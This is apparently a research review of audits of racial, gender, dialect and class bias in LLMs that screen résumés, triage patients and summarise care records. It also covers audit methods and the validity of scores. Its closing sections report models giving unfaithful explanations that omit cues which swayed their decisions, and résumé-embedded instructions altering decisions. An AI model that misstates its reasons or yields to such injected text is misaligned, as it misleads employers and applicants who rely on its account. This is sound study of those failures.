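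GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is also hard to compare with the gaps among human employers, because employers in the 2004 experiment called back fewer than one applicant in ten, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 per cent of candidates. It rejected roughly 10 per cent of candidates with Black names and 8 per cent of those with white names.

The preference for women also appears with non-American names. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), an audit set in Japan, all five models gave female names higher average scores, and the difference was significant for four of them.

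### Rating one applicant or ranking several

Audits of the same models have reached opposite conclusions. Lukk (2026) proposed in *FairFund-Bench* that the format of the question explains much of the disagreement. Lukk gave 14 models invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated one appeal at a time on a scale of 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher. When the models ranked several appeals side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below white claimants, and Black claimants placed about the same.

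The gaps between groups also depended on how obvious the comparison was. Lukk asked the models to divide $10,000 among claimants whose appeals differed only in the name, and nearly all of them gave everyone the same amount. When Lukk also varied the claimants' stories, using a balanced design to keep the comparison between groups fair, equal splits became rare and the average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

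Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each field, they took 12 applications and submitted each one under 40 different names. The models rated applications one at a time, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four.

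Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. They had planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female names in three fields and three formats. About two of the 36 would look significant by chance even if no model were biased, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, no comparison was significant.

A null result means little if the test could not have found a bias of the size in question. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore used equivalence tests, which show whether the data rule out a gap larger than a chosen margin. They took their margins from Lukk's results. For ratings in hiring, the data ruled out an advantage for Black names above 0.084 points, just under the margin of 0.090. For rankings in hiring, the data ruled out a penalty above 0.052 places, against a margin of 0.067, but only after the researchers had seen the first result and added more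 data. In lending and triage, the ranking tests could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places, so a penalty as large as the one Lukk found remains possible there.

They also added artificial gaps to the triage rankings to test whether their method could detect them. It estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. The disputed effects are about as small as the gaps it missed, so this check supports the null result less than the equivalence tests do.

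The ratings still slightly favoured Black names. In hiring, the advantage was 0.047 points, about half of Lukk's figure, and four of the five models showed it. Qwen3.5-397B, which Gao and colleagues also tested, favoured Black names in both audits. The two audits therefore differ less on the direction of bias than their headline results suggest. Both are consistent with a small preference for Black names when a model judges one application at a time.

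### When the model recognises the test

Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their earlier requests and asked what the requests had been for. When the applications differed only in names signalling race, the models described 89 per cent of the groups as tests of fairness or bias. When the applications also differed in quality, the figure was 2 per cent. A multiple-choice version of the question was misleading, because the models chose "a test of fairness" for 74 per cent of groups that contained no contrast in race or gender.

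Whenever the applications were identical, the models ranked all four equally. This may have been the right answer, since the instructions allowed ties and the models also tied every group in which the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The equal ranks therefore do not show that the models recognised the test and hid a preference. Either way, the test reveals little about how they would rank real applicants, whose files are never identical.

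The order of the list had an effect at least comparable to that of any name. The first candidate gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender on rankings. The estimates are too uncertain to say that order really has a larger effect. An employer can deal with the order effect by shuffling the list and averaging several runs. Without shuffling, a list in alphabetical order would favour the same surnames every time.

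### Other reasons why audits disagree

A model can favour a group on one question and disfavour it on another. Gerszberg and colleagues asked models how qualified a candidate was, whether to hire the candidate and what to pay. Most models rated women as better qualified and recommended hiring them more often, but offered them less money. In the worst case, one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men for consulting jobs, though the gap across all industries was under 3 cents. An audit of hiring alone would have found a bias in favour of women and missed the lower pay.

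Studies also differ in whether the model can declare a tie. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed equal ranks and concede that part of Lukk's reversal may come from forcing an order. A model that must rank four equally good applications may do so by their position in the list or by the name.

The text around the application also affects the result. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with simple tests in which an instruction not to discriminate had brought the gaps close to zero. They kept the instruction but added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black or female candidates. Requiring three commercial models to reason before answering removed their racial gap,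 but adding the top 10 per cent rule brought it back.

The wording of a job advertisement can even change the direction of a model's racial bias. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language led some models to favour non-white candidates, whereas language about cultural fit led models to penalise them. Two employers using the same model could therefore get opposite biases if they word their advertisements differently.

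Some disagreements come from mistakes in the audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white ones. But a flaw in how they assigned names had put more of the Black names on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

A subtler mistake makes random variation look like bias. An auditor testing six groups might compare the gap between the highest and lowest average scores with the gap between two runs of the same request. But six random numbers usually spread more widely than two. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with six groups and no bias, the gap between groups will on average be about 2.25 times the gap between runs. An early draft of the paper made this mistake, taking a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence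 of substantial bias when nearly all of it was what chance would produce. With the corrected method, the paper found only a small effect in hiring, where names suggesting white men scored lowest.

### What a null result certifies

An audit that finds no bias shows only that the models tested, given the applications and question used, had no gap large enough for the audit to detect. The value of that finding depends on how large a gap the audit could have missed. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, Vohra and Ravikiran estimated a gap of 0.2 percentage points against Black names, with an interval from 0.5 points against them to 0.2 in their favour. If 100,000 Black applicants went through such a system, a 0.5-point gap against them would mean 500 fewer callbacks.

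Smaller audits can miss much larger biases. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, compared how models treated otherwise identical patients of different races and sexes. In their larger study, of 17 models in 24 configurations, none of 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction, and the pain ratings were very close. But their first study, of four models and six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids. For those decisions, it is fair to conclude only that they detected no bias, not that there is none.

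Young and Matthews also found that the same white man received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital could therefore choose a system with no detectable bias that still undertreated or overtreated nearly everyone. They recommend testing each configuration that a hospital will use, with several names per group, and reporting how often its answers change when the request stays the same.

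An average gap of zero can also hide effects on individual applicants. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, each with three factual sentences and one assessing the candidate's fit for the job. When the name changed, the facts stayed largely the same but the assessment sometimes shifted, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. These shifts did not consistently harm any one group, but they changed some decisions when another model used the summaries to simulate hiring. An applicant who loses an interview this way has a complaint even if another applicant gains an interview. Auditors can look for such cases by counting the pairs of résumés that get different decisions, as well as averaging the gap, provided they subtract the changes that occur when the name stays the same.

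Differences between groups can be large for a single résumé too. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), one model gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with names associated with Hispanic men and 85 with names associated with South Asian women. An employer with a cut-off of 80 would typically reject the surgeon under the first set of names and interview them under the second.

Names are also an imperfect signal of race. Morla and colleagues point out that names carry hints of social class and familiarity, which an audit cannot fully separate from race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found that the size and even the direction of a racial gap could change when they used dialect or an explicit label instead of a name. An audit that finds no bias when names are changed therefore does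 not rule out bias when an applicant's writing reveals their race.

### Reporting bias as a risk

Most audits report the size of a gap but not how often an employer should expect one. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that people deciding whether to use a system need to know both how severe the harm would be and how uncertain it is. They reviewed 21 measures of fairness in hiring software and found that 20 captured only severity. Of 28 sets of results that used these measures, 21 gave single figures with no indication of how much they varied.

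To show the alternative, Wilson and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 study in which three LLMs ranked equally qualified candidates for real job descriptions. That study had reported that the models significantly preferred white names in 85.1 per cent of tests and Black names in 8.6 per cent. Those figures do not measure how lopsided a typical shortlist was.

The reanalysis used the disparate impact ratio, which divides the lower group's selection rate by the higher group's. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as discriminatory. For one model's ranking of Black and white men, the ratio averaged 0.763 but ranged from 0.042 to 1 across individual job searches. It fell below 0.8 in 55.41 per cent of searches and below 0.666, a stricter test for discrimination, in 20.72 per cent. Wilson and colleagues therefore put the chance of harm between about 20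 and 57 per cent, depending mainly on what counts as harm.

That range is more useful to an employer than the original percentages, but chance can inflate it. Suppose an employer uses a fair lottery to choose 50 people from 100 applicants, half of them Black and half white. About 32 per cent of such lotteries would produce a split of 22 to 28 or more uneven, which puts the ratio below 0.8, but only about 3 per cent would put it below 0.666. If the rankings contained similar random variation, much of the 55 per cent could be due to chance, but most of the 21 per cent could not. Narrow confidence intervals do not solve this, because they show only how precisely the researchers counted lopsided shortlists, whatever the cause.

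Wilson and colleagues also propose an AI Risk Report Card, a one-page summary of the use, the possible harm, its severity, its variability and the strength of the evidence. In their example, they describe the harm as moderate but rate the risk as very high because the evidence about real hiring is weak. Weak evidence raises the rating, which gives vendors a reason to collect better evidence. Nobody has yet tested whether employers understand the card or make better decisions with it.

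## Bias triggered by dialect, patient details and writing style

A model that gives two names the same score may still treat the people with those names unequally, because a file can reveal who someone is in other ways. A tenant may write in dialect, a hospital note may mention that a patient is homeless, and the style of a résumé may show whether the applicant used an LLM. Researchers test these cues much as they test names, but changing only the cue is harder. Rewriting a sentence in another dialect changes the sentence itself, and some details that reveal a person's group also matter to the decision, such as whether a patient being discharged has a home to go to.

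The studies also measure different things. Some find differences in text, such as a harsher adjective or a vaguer summary, and others find differences in recommendations, such as a referral. None of the studies of language models in this section observed a real decision about a real person, so they show how harm could arise but not how many people have suffered it.

### Dialect

People discriminate by dialect too. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a 1999 experiment in which one speaker phoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly white areas, the speaker got far fewer appointments when using African American English or Chicano English than when using standard American English.

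In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues adapted this kind of test to language models. They took tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in standard English, and put each into a sentence of the form "A person who says … is". Then they compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives such as "lazy" or "dirty" as the next word. Most of the models linked African American English to adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the prompt named the person's race instead, the same models produced fairly favourable adjectives. Larger models did no better, and training on human feedback widened the gap between the results for dialect and for named race.

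A likely reason is that people who rate a model's replies can mark down an openly racist one but do not see that "lazy" has become slightly more probable after a sentence in dialect. The training therefore changes what the model writes about race but leaves much of the underlying association in place. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) gives two more reasons. First, African American English makes up 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it. Second, reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, are on average 4 per cent less accurate on texts in this dialect and often prefer standard English, so training meant to improve a model's behaviour can teach it to avoid the dialect.

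Abdullah and Orji repeated the test on ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They used 260 sentences, each in four varieties: standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The prompts asked about the writer as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. For each adjective they calculated:

q = score(adjective | dialect) − score(adjective | standard American English)

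The score is the logarithm of the adjective's probability, adjusted for its length. If the model treats "risky" as a single unit of text and the word has a q of 0.1, it is about 10.5 per cent more probable after the dialect sentence, because e^0.1 ≈ 1.105.

All ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices, did better than standard American English when the writer was a prospective tenant but worse as the relationship became more personal. Since both Nigerian varieties point to the same nationality, the difference between them suggests that the models respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to its speakers' origin. One limitation is that an LLM generated the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked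 them. Another is that the finding concerns the probabilities the models assigned to words, not differences in the text they produced, and a tenant-screening program might never print those words.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings that a user would see. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. The study measured the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. When the models rated each tweet separately, they rated the standard English tweets as more articulate, with a gap of 0.59 to 0.69. The gap for determination was below 0.2.

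The gaps generally grew when the models saw both tweets together, by about 52 per cent on average for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for hiring because employers may ask a model to compare candidates. Models in the name audits could rate two identical applications equally, but two tweets in different dialects always contain differences that a model can react to.

Kondapally and colleagues also contradict part of the earlier result. Hofmann and colleagues had found more favourable answers when the prompt named the race, but in Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side comparisons, two of the three models became more biased when the prompt named the dialect. This may be because training taught models to be careful with the phrase "a Black person" but not with the name of a dialect.

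These ratings show only a difference in the text the models produced, since the models were not asked to recommend anything. Part of the gap may reflect informality. The dialect tweets were spontaneous, while paid workers wrote the standard versions, and the largest gaps were for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, on which any casual message might score badly. Even if informality explains part of the gap, a tenant would still be harmed if their casual message counted against them.

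Kondapally and colleagues retrained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings, but in side-by-side comparisons afterwards, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for the other eight. Neither they nor Abdullah and Orji tested the strongest commercial models of 2026, so the size of the bias in those models remains unknown.

### Patient details

In medicine, a label in the patient's notes often triggers the bias. The largest study of this kind, by Omar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mount Sinai, the hospital system where several of the researchers work, reports in *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* that the team gave each of 1,000 emergency cases 32 different patient backgrounds while keeping the clinical details the same. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, or about six per model for each version of a case.

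The models sometimes changed their advice on how urgent a case was, which tests to run, how to treat the patient and whether to assess the patient's mental health. They more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further testing for low-income patients. *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, UCSF's summary of the paper, adds that the models were much more likely to send patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations, even when these were not clinically necessary. Instructing GPT-4o, one of the models, to avoid bias helped in 67 per cent of cases.

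These are differences in recommendations for simulated patients. With 1.7 million answers, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the number of answers is little guide to how large the bias is. The direction of the differences is still informative, since some disadvantaged patients were recommended more intervention, which can also do harm. An unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and a psychiatric referral may distract a doctor from a physical illness.

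Three of the same researchers contributed to a later study, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten models on 100 cases of stomach and bowel complaints. Each case had 33 versions with a social label and one without, and the models answered four questions about each version, for 136,000 answers in total. The answers differed most clearly on referral for mental health care. Compared with the unlabelled patient, the odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for a homeless Black patient, 1.50 times as high for a Black transgender woman and 1.49 times as high for a patient with a low income.

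If a model refers 20 per cent of unlabelled patients, an odds ratio of 1.63 means it refers about 29 per cent of labelled ones. The odds rise by 63 per cent, from 0.25 to about 0.41, but the number of referrals rises by less. The nine extra referrals per 100 patients would still be noticeable in a clinic.

It is less clear whether they would be wrong. Homelessness and unemployment can damage a person's mental health, so a doctor might have good reason to ask about it. Levartovsky and colleagues compared labelled patients with an unlabelled one. This shows that the label changed the advice, but not which advice was better. Omar and colleagues have a stronger case for calling the differences bias because, according to UCSF, the differences did not match what doctors would recommend. The difference in scans is also harder to defend, since a high income does not make a scan more useful.

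The results also suggest that safety training misses bias triggered by explicit labels like these, as well as by hidden cues. The people who rate a model's replies may have little reason to mark down a referral for mental health care, because it sounds considerate.

Other clinical studies found smaller or less consistent effects. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three Chinese models on 19 cases, changing the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. In 11 cases, at least one change significantly altered how high the models ranked the diagnosis that experts considered most likely. Sex affected the ranking in eight cases and insurance in two. In both insurance cases, the models ranked that diagnosis higher for insured patients, but the other changes did not consistently disadvantage any group. In their treatment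 advice, however, the models more often referred uninsured, poor and minority patients to another hospital. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found no significant racial bias in texts ChatGPT-3.5 wrote for HIV patients.

In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 9,600 nursing plans that GPT-4 wrote for a heart patient who had insulted a nurse after a failed injection. Plans for patients with low incomes were 10 per cent less likely to suggest changes to their surroundings, and plans for elderly patients were 62 per cent more likely to involve the family. Experienced nurses rated a sample of 500 plans at 4.47 out of 5 on average. Plans for urban patients scored 0.22 points higher for completeness than plans for rural patients. These are mostly modest differences in text, and they come from a single scenario.

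The results probably differ partly because the studies tested different patient details. Young and Matthews, who detected no bias in pain treatment, varied only race and sex. In the gastroenterology study, poverty, homelessness and transgender identity had clear effects. A hospital that tests a system only for bias by race and sex could miss these effects.

### Summaries of care records

A summary can disadvantage someone even if it recommends nothing. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used a London council's records of 617 older people, with real names removed. Llama 3 tidied each record and produced a second version with the gender swapped, and Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings.

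Summaries by Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, showed no significant differences between men and women. Those by Google's Gemma, from the same year, did. Gemma used about 5 per cent more words about physical health for men and 8 per cent more about mental health. Individual words differed much more:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Times used for women | Times used for men |
|---|---|---|
| disabled | 1 | 18 |
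| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The word "text" is common in the women's summaries because Gemma often began them by describing the document instead of the person. In one pair of summaries, Gemma described the man as an 84-year-old living alone with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. It described the woman with the same record as independent "despite her limitations". In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and the woman's called these "health complications".

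Rickman checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men. Across all four models, he found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million possible instances, so the gap came mainly from Gemma leaving out or softening women's conditions. A manager would struggle to notice this, as with other omissions.

Councils allocate care by need, so a more negative summary may bring a person more help. Software that measures the tone of a text rated Gemma's summaries of men as more negative, which an auditor could easily mistake for bias against men.

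The study shows a difference in text but does not show that care differed. Rickman expects that a worker who meets the person will correct some, but probably not all, of the first impression. The records were also under 500 words, and both models are old and small by current standards. Still, it is useful for a buyer to know that two models of the same generation performed so differently on the same records.

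### Preference for machine-written text

Writing style unrelated to race or sex can also put an applicant at a disadvantage. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written before LLMs were common and had several models write a new opening summary for each one, based on the rest of the résumé. They then gave each model its own summary and the human-written one, without the rest of the résumé, and had it choose the stronger.

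If *p* is the share of pairs in which a model chooses its own version, Xu and colleagues define its self-preference as:

self-preference = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

After Xu and colleagues controlled for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the five largest models scored between 67 and 82 per cent. A score of 82 per cent means that the model chose its own summary over the human one in 91 per cent of pairs. To check whether the models' summaries were simply better, the researchers asked people to judge some of the pairs without knowing who had written each summary. The three models tested this way chose their own summaries even where people preferred the human ones. The check was small, with three people judging 30 pairs for each comparison.

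Some of this apparent self-preference may be a preference for a polished style that LLMs share. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more often than not, and preferences for one model's writing over another's were generally weaker than preferences for a model's writing over a human's. If style is the cause, using almost any LLM would give an applicant an advantage over someone who wrote without help.

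To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool held five human-written résumés and copies of the same five with summaries written by the screening model, which then had to pick four of the ten. The copies with the model's summaries were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than the originals, depending on the occupation. At 60 per cent, they would take about 2.5 of the four places instead of an even two. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting. The difference in these simulated recommendations probably includes some reward for better writing, since the simulation held the candidates' qualifications constant but not the quality of the prose.

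Telling the models to ignore who had written the text reduced GPT-4o's self-preference from 82 to 61 per cent and Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced GPT-4o's to 30 per cent, but much of that drop could come from noise in the added votes. Two extra voters choosing at random would halve any preference, taking GPT-4o's self-preference from 82 to 41 per cent, but they would also halve its preference for good candidates.

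### Rare extreme cases

The studies above compare groups, but averages can hide harm to individuals, as with the name audits. Nghiem and colleagues generated each résumé summary twice under the same name to measure random variation, then set a threshold that only 5 per cent of the resulting differences exceeded. They then counted how often changing the name produced a difference above that threshold. This happened more often than random variation would explain for the three open-weight models, while GPT-4o-mini stayed close to the random level.

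The wording in these extreme cases is never insulting. In one, Llama assessed the same résumé for a chief executive post under two names. It wrote that the applicant had "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and experience of "staff management" under a Black man's name. A program that measures how far a text presents someone as taking charge scored the first assessment at 0.08 and the second at 0.90.

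Nghiem and colleagues then had two models act as recruiters and score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. Every résumé had eight versions with different names. If *k* of the eight reach the cut-off score, *k*(8 − *k*) of the 28 possible pairs of names get opposite decisions. For example, if two names reach the cut-off and six don't, 12 of the 28 pairs (43 per cent) get opposite decisions. The table gives the average share of such pairs for a cut-off of 6, using summaries by Gemma.

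| What the judging model read | Opposite decisions, GPT-4o-mini judging | Opposite decisions, Gemma judging |
|---|---|---|
| Full résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the sentence assessing fit | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole four-sentence summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Average scores differed significantly between racial and gender groups when the models read the full résumé. Those differences disappeared when GPT-4o-mini read only the assessment, but the name affected more applicants' results. An auditor who compared only group averages would have missed this effect and approved the less stable method.

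The overall rate fell again when the judging models read the whole summary, but large differences remained in some cases. Nghiem and colleagues looked at the tenth of cases in which the assessments varied most. In 15.2 per cent of these, the scores for one résumé still differed by two points or more between names, compared with 7.2 per cent when the models read the résumé itself. The difference in text carried over into the recommendations, which were simulated without a human recruiter.

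Part of this is general instability rather than bias. In 72 to 88 per cent of the cases where a name had an extreme effect, the assessment also varied extremely when the name stayed the same. The name mostly made an already erratic assessment worse. For the applicant, a rejection that depends on a random choice of words is as unjustified as one that depends on a name. But the overlap makes such cases easier to find, because an employer can run each résumé twice under the applicant's own name and send those with very different assessments to a person, without knowing anyone's race or sex.

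## Whether scores and stated reasons follow the evidence

An audit for bias checks that a score stays the same when something irrelevant changes. To be valid, the score must also change when something relevant does. A program that gave every applicant 80 out of 100 would pass any audit that changes only the name, but it would be useless to an employer trying to tell strong applicants from weak ones. Many systems also give a written reason for the score, which should fit the applicant's file too.

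### Fair-looking scores from systems that cannot judge

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025, revised 2026) found a system similar to this imaginary one. The study tested the free versions of eight chatbots on three invented résumés, each written for a different job: finance director, human resources manager and a senior post in a bank's fraud division. To test the chatbots' competence, Webster also submitted each résumé for the other two jobs.

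For the HR job, the fast version of ChatGPT gave the HR résumé 83 points and the other two 61 and 24. The fast version of Grok gave the same three résumés 92, 92 and 89. Yet that version of Grok had looked unbiased in Webster's test, where its average scores for the finance and HR résumés stayed the same when the name changed.

Webster then wrote two résumés for the finance job, both describing careers in the service industry. One was clear and honest. The other was full of financial terms used nonsensically, as in a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. Both deserved a low score, but Grok gave the honest one 15 and the nonsensical one 92, apparently because it was responding to vocabulary. ChatGPT gave both a low score and described the nonsensical one as satire or an incoherent imitation.

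Comparing names only with each other can also miss a fault that affects all of them. The fast version of Gemini scored the fraud résumé 8 to 24 points lower with each of the names than with the name blacked out.

These chatbots date from mid-2025, and a test with three résumés and one prompt is too small to rank products. But an employer can easily run the same check on a current system by submitting a few applications that any recruiter would reject.

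### Picking the better candidate

A harder test uses candidates who differ only slightly, but then the tester has to know which one is better. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, solved this by building pairs in which one candidate has everything the other has and something more. If R(a) is the set of candidate *a*'s job-relevant qualifications, a valid system follows two rules:

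- Criterion validity: if R(a) contains all of R(b) and more, choose *a*.
- Discriminant validity: if R(a) = R(b), declare a tie.

When the candidates differed by three qualifications, five of the nine models chose the better one at least 95 per cent of the time. When they differed by one, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, did so 87 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on which LLM had written the résumés, and GPT-4o-mini did so 50 to 59 per cent of the time. For most models, nearly all the mistakes were ties between candidates who were not equally qualified. These ties do less harm than choosing the worse candidate if a person looks at the tied applications.

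Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, and criterion validity fell by 9 percentage points on average. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Better candidate chosen | Equal candidates tied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 98% |

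Llama 3.3 70B treated nearly all equal candidates equally, but it also rated the candidates as tied in 57 per cent of the pairs in which one was better. An auditor who tested only equal candidates would rank it above GPT-5.

Newer models probably do better. The test also shows only whether a model takes account of the qualifications listed in the job advertisement, not whether those qualifications predict good work.

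### Six ways of asking for a judgment

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb examined how the form of the question affects the answer. They took 14 jobs in India, from backend engineer to orthopaedic surgeon, and had an LLM write a résumé for each that contained only the required qualifications. Then they made variants by removing one, two or three required qualifications, or by adding one, two or three preferred ones. Each job had three qualifications of each kind, so there were seven possible removals and seven possible additions. Including the original, there were 15 résumés per job and 210 in all. Experts who compared some pairs of résumés agreed with the intended order in about 80 per cent of their judgments.

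Four open-weight models judged the résumés in six ways: pass or fail, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which a model's average judgment fell, as it should, when résumés lacked required qualifications.

| Model | One missing: pass/fail | One missing: 1–5 | One missing: 0–100 | Three missing: pass/fail | Three missing: 1–5 | Three missing: 0–100 |
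|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 9 | 12 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Scores followed the evidence better than pass-or-fail decisions because a pass or fail shows only whether an applicant is above or below a threshold. MiniMax-M3 gave the backend engineer's original résumé an average of 72.0 points, compared with 59.5 for the version without three required qualifications and 81.2 for the version with three preferred ones added. But when asked for a pass or fail, it passed every version every time. All three averages were above its implicit pass mark, which Roy and colleagues estimated at 53.

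The comparison slightly favours scores. Random variation alone would lower the average score by a fraction of a point for about half the jobs, but it would not move a pass rate stuck at 100 per cent. Chance cannot plausibly explain drops in the average score for 13 or 14 of the 14 jobs, but it may explain part of the scores' advantage over pass rates when only one qualification was missing.

A score can move in the right direction and still lead to the wrong decision. The four models' implicit pass marks ranged from 53 to 73, so an employer who changed models but kept the same cut-off could pass different candidates. The models also weighed qualifications differently. Removing the backend engineer's database experience lowered the score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the employer doesn't specify these weights, they will depend on which model it chooses.

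A checklist can fail to reveal that a résumé contains no evidence of a required skill, even though it should make errors easier to find by showing each qualification separately. All four models reliably detected qualifications that Roy and colleagues had added, but they were worse at detecting missing ones, with rates from 26 per cent for MiniMax-M3 to 87 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Roy and colleagues also compared surnames linked to India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes with other surnames and found no significant difference overall. Individual scores sometimes differed sharply. For instance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a surgeon's résumé 30 points under one surname and 70 under another. The researchers picked out such examples after seeing the results, and the examples did not all favor the same group, so they may reflect instability more than bias.

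### When the order decides

All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it was presented second. The increase was 58 per cent for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These two models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it was presented first. In groups of four résumés, the strongest did best when it was presented last.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had models decide legal disputes and found that some favoured the party presented first and others the party presented second. An employer therefore can't correct for order by assuming that models always favour the same position. A safer method is to run each comparison in both orders and accept only results that agree. This is practical for pairs, but four résumés have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million.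 Scoring each résumé separately avoids the problem, though the employer then has to find a sensible cut-off.

### Reasons that did not produce the decision

A model writes its reasons the same way it writes everything else, by producing probable text. If it gives the score before the reason, as in Webster's prompt, the reason cannot have affected the score. After a low score, the model will tend to list weaknesses, whatever lowered the score. If the model reasons first, its reasoning can influence the score, but something else may still determine it.

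*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes a widely used definition by Jacovi and Goldberg, under which an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite one that did not influence it.

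In the paper's example, a model compares two applicants for a nursing job: a compassionate and highly intelligent man of 54, and a woman of 26 who enjoys helping people and solves problems well. The model favours the woman by 74 per cent to 26. If its explanation cites only her problem-solving when age or sex also affected the choice, the explanation is incomplete. A tester could check for this by deleting the ages and sexes and asking again, but not by reading the explanation.

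*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted irrelevant cues in the prompt, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, do better but are far from reliable. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that such models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

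False reasons also appear without planted cues. Castleman and colleagues found that some models described two candidates as equally qualified but then chose one for "better formatting", although the résumés were formatted similarly.

Roy and colleagues found that unauthorised instructions could sometimes change a model's decision, though safeguards made this much rarer. They then checked, in 2,191 cases, whether the model's reasons still fitted the résumé and the decision. All 93 changed decisions had a new fault in the justification, compared with 8 of the 2,098 unchanged ones.

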